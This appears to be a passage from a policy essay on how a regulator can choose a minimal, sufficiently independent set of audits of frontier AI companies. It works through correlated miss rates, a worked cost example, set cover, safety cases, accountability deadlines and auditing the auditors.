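| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions put to several versions of the model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
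| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to every model and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
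| 4, very high | Continuous; several independently chosen teams, surprise inspections, hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

By these estimates, two audits at level 1 cost about as much as one at level 2. The pair may catch more of the dangers that standard tests can reveal, because one auditor can correct the other's mistakes. But if the company shows auditors only its favourable test results, both will probably be fooled, since auditors at level 1 take its statements largely at face value. If each auditor misses every such deception, adding the second does not improve detection. The regulator should therefore choose a level that can detect the failure before it considers paying for a second audit.

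Deeper audits still need redundancy. Brundage and colleagues' level 3 assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Their level 4 calls for several teams with no shared dependencies, so they rely on redundancy most where deception is their greatest concern.

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. They call the levels preliminary sketches and give no miss rates for them. A regulator can therefore use the levels to rule out audits that are too shallow, but needs another source for miss rates.

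### Audits that could fail together

A company's assurance map shows who examines each risk. To see which audits could fail together, the regulator needs to add what method each audit uses, what evidence it mainly relies on and who pays for it.

For each pair that matches on any of these, the regulator should estimate β, the share of misses with a common cause. Using the same β for every pair would be simpler but would hide the main advantage of an unusual method.

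The regulator can sometimes lower β without buying a different audit. If two firms both plan to read the same summary of security incidents, the regulator can require one of them to work from the original logs. If the company would otherwise hire both firms itself, a public fund could pay one of them instead.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator requires that a company's audits miss at most 5 per cent of dangerous capabilities, 10 per cent of security weaknesses and 10 per cent of breaches of the company's own rules. Six audits are available, and each detects only one kind of failure.

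| Audit | Looks for | Expert-weeks | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test X | Dangerous capabilities | 10 | 20% |
| Capability test Y, same method as X | Dangerous capabilities | 10 | 20% |
| Capability test Z, different method | Dangerous capabilities | 14 | 20% |
| Penetration test (an attempted break-in) | Security weaknesses | 8 | 10% |
| Governance audit | Breaches of the rules | 6 | 20% |
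| Review of incident records | Breaches of the rules | 3 | 50% |

The penetration test meets the security target by itself. Neither of the two audits that look for rule breaches meets its target alone, but if their misses are independent, together they miss 10 per cent of them (0.2 × 0.5), which just meets the target. These three audits take 17 weeks.

For dangerous capabilities, the cheapest pair is X and Y. If they are independent, they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, and the whole set costs 37 weeks. But X and Y use the same method. If half of their misses have a common cause, the beta-factor formula gives a joint miss rate of

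0.5 × 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2)² = 0.11,

or 11 per cent, more than twice the target. Adding more tests of this kind can't help enough, because the common cause alone accounts for 10 per cent.

Test Z is no more accurate than Y and costs four weeks more, so a buyer who compared only price and accuracy would never choose it. But if only 5 per cent of its misses have a common cause with those of X, the pair misses

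0.05 × 0.2 + (0.95 × 0.2)² = 0.046,

or 4.6 per cent.

| Capability tests | Share of misses with a common cause | Dangerous capabilities missed | Cost of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | – | 20% | 27 weeks |
| X and Y | None | 4% | 37 weeks |
| X and Y | 50% | 11% | 37 weeks |
| X, Y and a third test of the same kind | 50% | 10.1% | 47 weeks |
| X and Z | 5% | 4.6% | 41 weeks |

Meeting every target therefore takes at least 41 weeks, using X, Z, the penetration test, the governance audit and the review of incident records. Y could replace X without changing the total. The set also passes the removal step. Without either X or Z, the company's audits would miss 20 per cent of dangerous capabilities. Without the penetration test, nobody would look for security weaknesses. The miss rate for rule breaches would rise to 20 per cent without the records review and to 50 per cent without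 the governance audit.

If the regulator had only 37 weeks, it could not meet all three targets. It could keep X and Y and miss 11 per cent of dangerous capabilities, or it could choose X and Z (the penetration test and the records review), which take 35 weeks, and miss half of the rule breaches. Either choice might be defensible, but the regulator should say which target it has given up. If it assumed that X and Y were independent, it would not see that it had to choose.

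### The set cover problem

The fifth step is a version of what mathematicians call the set cover problem. *A New View of Classification in Astronomy with the Archetype Technique* (2016) gives the standard form with costs, which translates easily to audits. Let cⱼ be the cost of audit j, and let xⱼ be 1 if the regulator buys it and 0 if not. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if audit j covers failure i and 0 if not. The regulator wants to make the total cost

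Σ cⱼxⱼ

as small as possible, while for every failure i

Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1.

The second condition says that at least one audit in the set covers each failure.

Software testers have a similar problem, because a program's tests often overlap and each takes time to run. *SeqTG* (2026) generates a list of tests, then uses set cover to find the smallest group that still covers every required interaction. But a test can run a faulty line of code without revealing the fault, and an audit can cover a risk and still miss the fault. Choosing audits this way therefore requires the rate at which each audit misses each risk, instead of a yes or no for whether it covers that risk.

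If audits miss faults independently, the regulator can combine their miss rates by adding halvings. An audit that misses 50 per cent of faults provides one halving of the number that get through, and one that misses 25 per cent provides two. A miss rate of 20 per cent is worth about 2.32 halvings, and the target of 5 per cent requires 4.32. Tests X and Y would provide 4.64 if they were independent. With half of their misses in common, they provide only 3.18, so Y adds just 0.86 to X's 2.32. When audits share causes of failure, their halvings can't simply be added, so the regulator has to calculate the joint miss rate of each combination.

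*On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (2022) notes that finding the exact best combination of software tests may require checking every possible group, which is infeasible for realistic programs. Regulators choose among far fewer audits. Six audits can form only 64 groups, and 20 can form about a million, which a computer can check quickly.

Someone choosing audits by hand will probably keep adding whichever one covers the most new failures for its cost. *AIM* (2024), which selects inputs for security tests, notes that this "greedy" method approximates set cover very efficiently. However, the result can include unnecessary audits. Suppose there are six possible failures and three audits at the same price. Audit A covers failures 1, 2, 3 and 4, audit B covers 1, 3 and 5, and audit C covers 2, 4 and 6. The greedy buyer starts with A, then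 needs B for failure 5 and C for failure 6. Removing each audit in turn shows that B and C cover all six failures without A.

The removal step can't find every saving. In the worked example, if X and Y really were independent, a set with Y and Z would pass the removal test at 41 weeks, although X and Y would be sufficient and take four weeks less. The regulator needs to compare whole sets as well as remove individual audits.

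An audit that detects two kinds of failure can also change which set is the smallest sufficient one. Suppose the penetration testers notice half of all rule breaches, because they see staff sharing passwords and leaving doors open. If their misses are independent of the governance auditors' misses, the two audits together meet the 10 per cent target, and the regulator can drop the records review. The set then takes 38 weeks instead of 41, but it depends more heavily on the penetration testers, because two targets would now be missed if they did their work badly.

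Software researchers have found that covering every item isn't always enough. *Scalable Similarity-Aware Test Suite Minimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reduced set of tests can cover every statement and known fault but still concentrate on one feature and leave out others. *Requirements Coverage-Guided Minimization for Natural Language Test Cases* (2025), on automotive systems, requires the tests to cover every requirement within a budget and also tries to keep them different from one another. For audits, estimating β for each pair has a similar effect, because near-copies then count for less.

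### The argument behind the numbers

Choosing the cheapest set of audits doesn't give a reason to believe the miss rates. The regulator can use a safety case, which is a structured argument, to explain why they should be believed.

In the example, the main claim would be that the company's audits meet all three targets. Under it would be a claim for each target, and under each of those, the facts it depends on. The claim about dangerous capabilities depends on three facts: X misses no more than 20 per cent, Z misses no more than 20 per cent, and the two have few misses in common. Each fact needs its own evidence, such as results from planted-fault tests. A reader can then see that good evidence about X and Z separately doesn't support the claim that they have few misses in common.

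Brundage and colleagues want researchers to develop an "organizational safety and security case", which would combine different kinds of evidence into one picture of a company's risks. Such a document can be as incomplete as the Nimrod safety case. If the regulator has no evidence for a number in the new safety case, the gap should be marked beside the number, and the regulator should treat the target as unmet until someone supplies the evidence.

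### Who must act

For each kind of finding, the regulator should name the body that must act, the deadline and what counts as an answer. In the example, the company's chief executive might have a day to stop a release after an auditor reports a dangerous capability. The head of security might have a week to repair a weakness, and a board committee a month to deal with a breach of the rules. A different body can act on each kind of finding, as long as nobody can reasonably believe that the duty belongs to someone else.

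A named body may still do nothing, so the regulator can name a successor. If the chief executive hasn't answered within the day, a public official then has to decide by the next day. This keeps some of the protection that foreign regulators provided in the 737 MAX crisis, without leaving two bodies to wait for each other.

Someone also has to answer for the quality of the findings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit team drawn from several organisations must prevent "accountability dilution". They propose that a lead auditor coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the scope, conclusions and report. That is sensible within one audit, but if the same firm led every audit in the set, its mistakes could cause all of them to fail.

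### Testing the set and auditing the auditors

The regulator can use planted faults to replace its first guesses with measurements. For instance, if the regulator expected X and Z together to miss fewer than 5 of 100 planted capabilities, but they missed 9, it would have good reason to raise its estimate of β and look for a third method.

The estimates will go out of date even if they were right at first. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions each audit's conclusions depend on, and that the conclusions be downgraded automatically when those conditions change. They suggest examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing new models when companies release them, and continuously monitoring settings that change from day to day. A regulator can revise its set of audits on the same schedule, instead of repeating the whole procedure for every change.

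An individual company has little reason to pay for research that might show that its cheapest auditor is bad. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could do this research for the whole industry. It would also accredit auditors and set standards subject to final government approval, and it could fine auditors or refer them for enforcement after serious violations. As a non-profit, it could pay more than the government does, which would help it hire people who might otherwise join AI companies.

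Brundage and colleagues suggest that the body choosing the audits use backchecks, in which a second auditor gets the same access as the first. They also suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Auditors can agree and still be wrong, so the body would need to test them with planted faults too.

Several governments could appoint and remove the board members of an auditor of auditors, to limit political influence. Many of the members would come from outside both AI and auditing, so that the industry had less influence too. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, says that his organisation will probably do some of the work of auditing auditors, using "soft pressure" instead of legal powers. He also worries that auditors might produce "zillions of low-grade audits" to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. An auditor of auditors would be particularly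 useful then, because both the number of audits and their miss rates would rise.

H.R. 9925, the frontier AI bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give part of this role to a government official. The official would license verifiers and would have to revoke a licence if new technology made a verifier's methods obsolete. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many verifiers there were, how much work they could take on and how independent they were of the AI industry. The bill would not require licences for compliance auditors.

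Recent inspection results from the American accounting board on which Brundage and colleagues modelled their proposal show how hard it is to judge such a body from outside. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that in the board's 2022 and 2023 inspections of the four largest audit firms, 26 per cent of the audits examined had serious deficiencies, meaning that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The rate fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in 2025.

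Chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. The auditors may have improved, but the inspectors may also have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The board published a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but none explaining this one. The article suggests leniency but describes any explanation as speculative, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret.

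A body that inspects AI auditors could make its own results easier to check by publishing how many planted faults each audit firm missed. A lenient inspector can excuse poor paperwork but can't easily report a missed fault as detected, although an inspector determined to help a firm could plant easier faults. The body could also publish how many findings its inspectors proposed and how many its board removed.

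This body would not appear in any company's minimal set, because it would find few faults directly and the removal step would drop it. But without it, or someone else doing the same job, the regulator would know little about the miss rates of the audits in the set. Its cost should therefore be shared as part of running the procedure.

### Guesses, unknown failures and margins

Critics can object that the detection rates in such a calculation are guesses, and the worked example is very sensitive to them. If X and Z each miss 21 per cent of dangerous capabilities instead of 20, the pair misses slightly more than 5 per cent and fails its target. The two audits that look for rule breaches have no margin. They might both rely on the company's own records, so it was optimistic to treat them as independent. If the records review missed 55 per cent instead of 50 per cent of the breaches that the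 governance audit had overlooked, the pair would miss 11 per cent of all breaches.

Ranges show the uncertainty in these estimates better than single values do. Suppose X and Z each miss between 15 and 25 per cent, and between none and 10 per cent of their misses have a common cause. Together they then miss between 2.3 and 7.6 per cent. The regulator could spend ten more weeks adding Y. If Y still missed half of what X misses, the worst case would fall to about 5.1 per cent, just above the target. Alternatively, the regulator could first spend some of those ten weeks measuring how often X and Z each miss and how many of their misses have a common cause. If these figures were no more than 20 per cent and 8 per cent respectively, X and Z would be enough.

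The ends of a range are also guesses, but working through them shows which guesses could change the decision. For a failure that could kill many people, the regulator should require the set of audits to meet its target even in the worst case. For minor breaches of company rules, meeting the target at the middle of the range is probably enough.

A more serious objection is that audits chosen to catch a list of failures can't be designed to catch failures that aren't on it, such as the volcanic ash that stopped the 747's engines. The removal step makes this worse by eliminating any audit that doesn't serve a stated target.

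The regulator should therefore include one open-ended audit without a checklist and exempt it from removal. Brundage and colleagues want most audits to follow a standard process, but they consider loosely structured attempts to break a system essential for discovering new ways it can fail. They also want auditors to be free to change the scope when they find something unexpected. In the example, the regulator might give a small team five weeks and access to the whole company, and ask it to find serious problems that the other auditors are not looking for. The regulator then adds any new kind of failure the team finds to the list and sets a target for it.

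The findings can also give a rough idea of how incomplete the list is. If auditors have found 40 serious problems, and 6 of them are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next problem will be of a new kind is roughly 6 in 40, or 15 per cent. Ecologists use the same rule to estimate how often they will find a new species. The rule can't account for failures that none of the auditors' methods can detect, so a low figure doesn't mean that the list is complete.

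The remaining objection is that a minimal set has no margin. By definition, losing any one audit leaves a target unmet, which makes the set "error-intolerant" in Landau and Chisholm's sense. An audit could be lost if the audit firm goes bankrupt, loses its accreditation or turns out to be owned by one of the company's investors.

A permanent backup for every audit would add a lot of work. In the example, the company would need another capability test with a third method, a second penetration test and a second governance audit. If the new capability test took as many weeks as Z, the backups would add 28 weeks to the original 41. A shared reserve of 14 weeks would be enough to replace any one of the audits, as long as two didn't fail in the same year and the regulator had found replacement auditors in advance.

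A reserve auditor helps only when the regulator knows that an audit has failed. It can replace a firm that has dropped out or done badly in a planted-fault test, but the regulator won't call on it if an auditor misses a fault and nobody notices. The audits in the set therefore have to meet their targets without the reserve.

Adding five weeks for the open-ended audit and 14 in reserve raises the budget from 41 weeks to 60. If nothing has gone wrong by the end of the year, the regulator can use the reserve to have a new team repeat part of an audit, which would improve its estimates for the following year.
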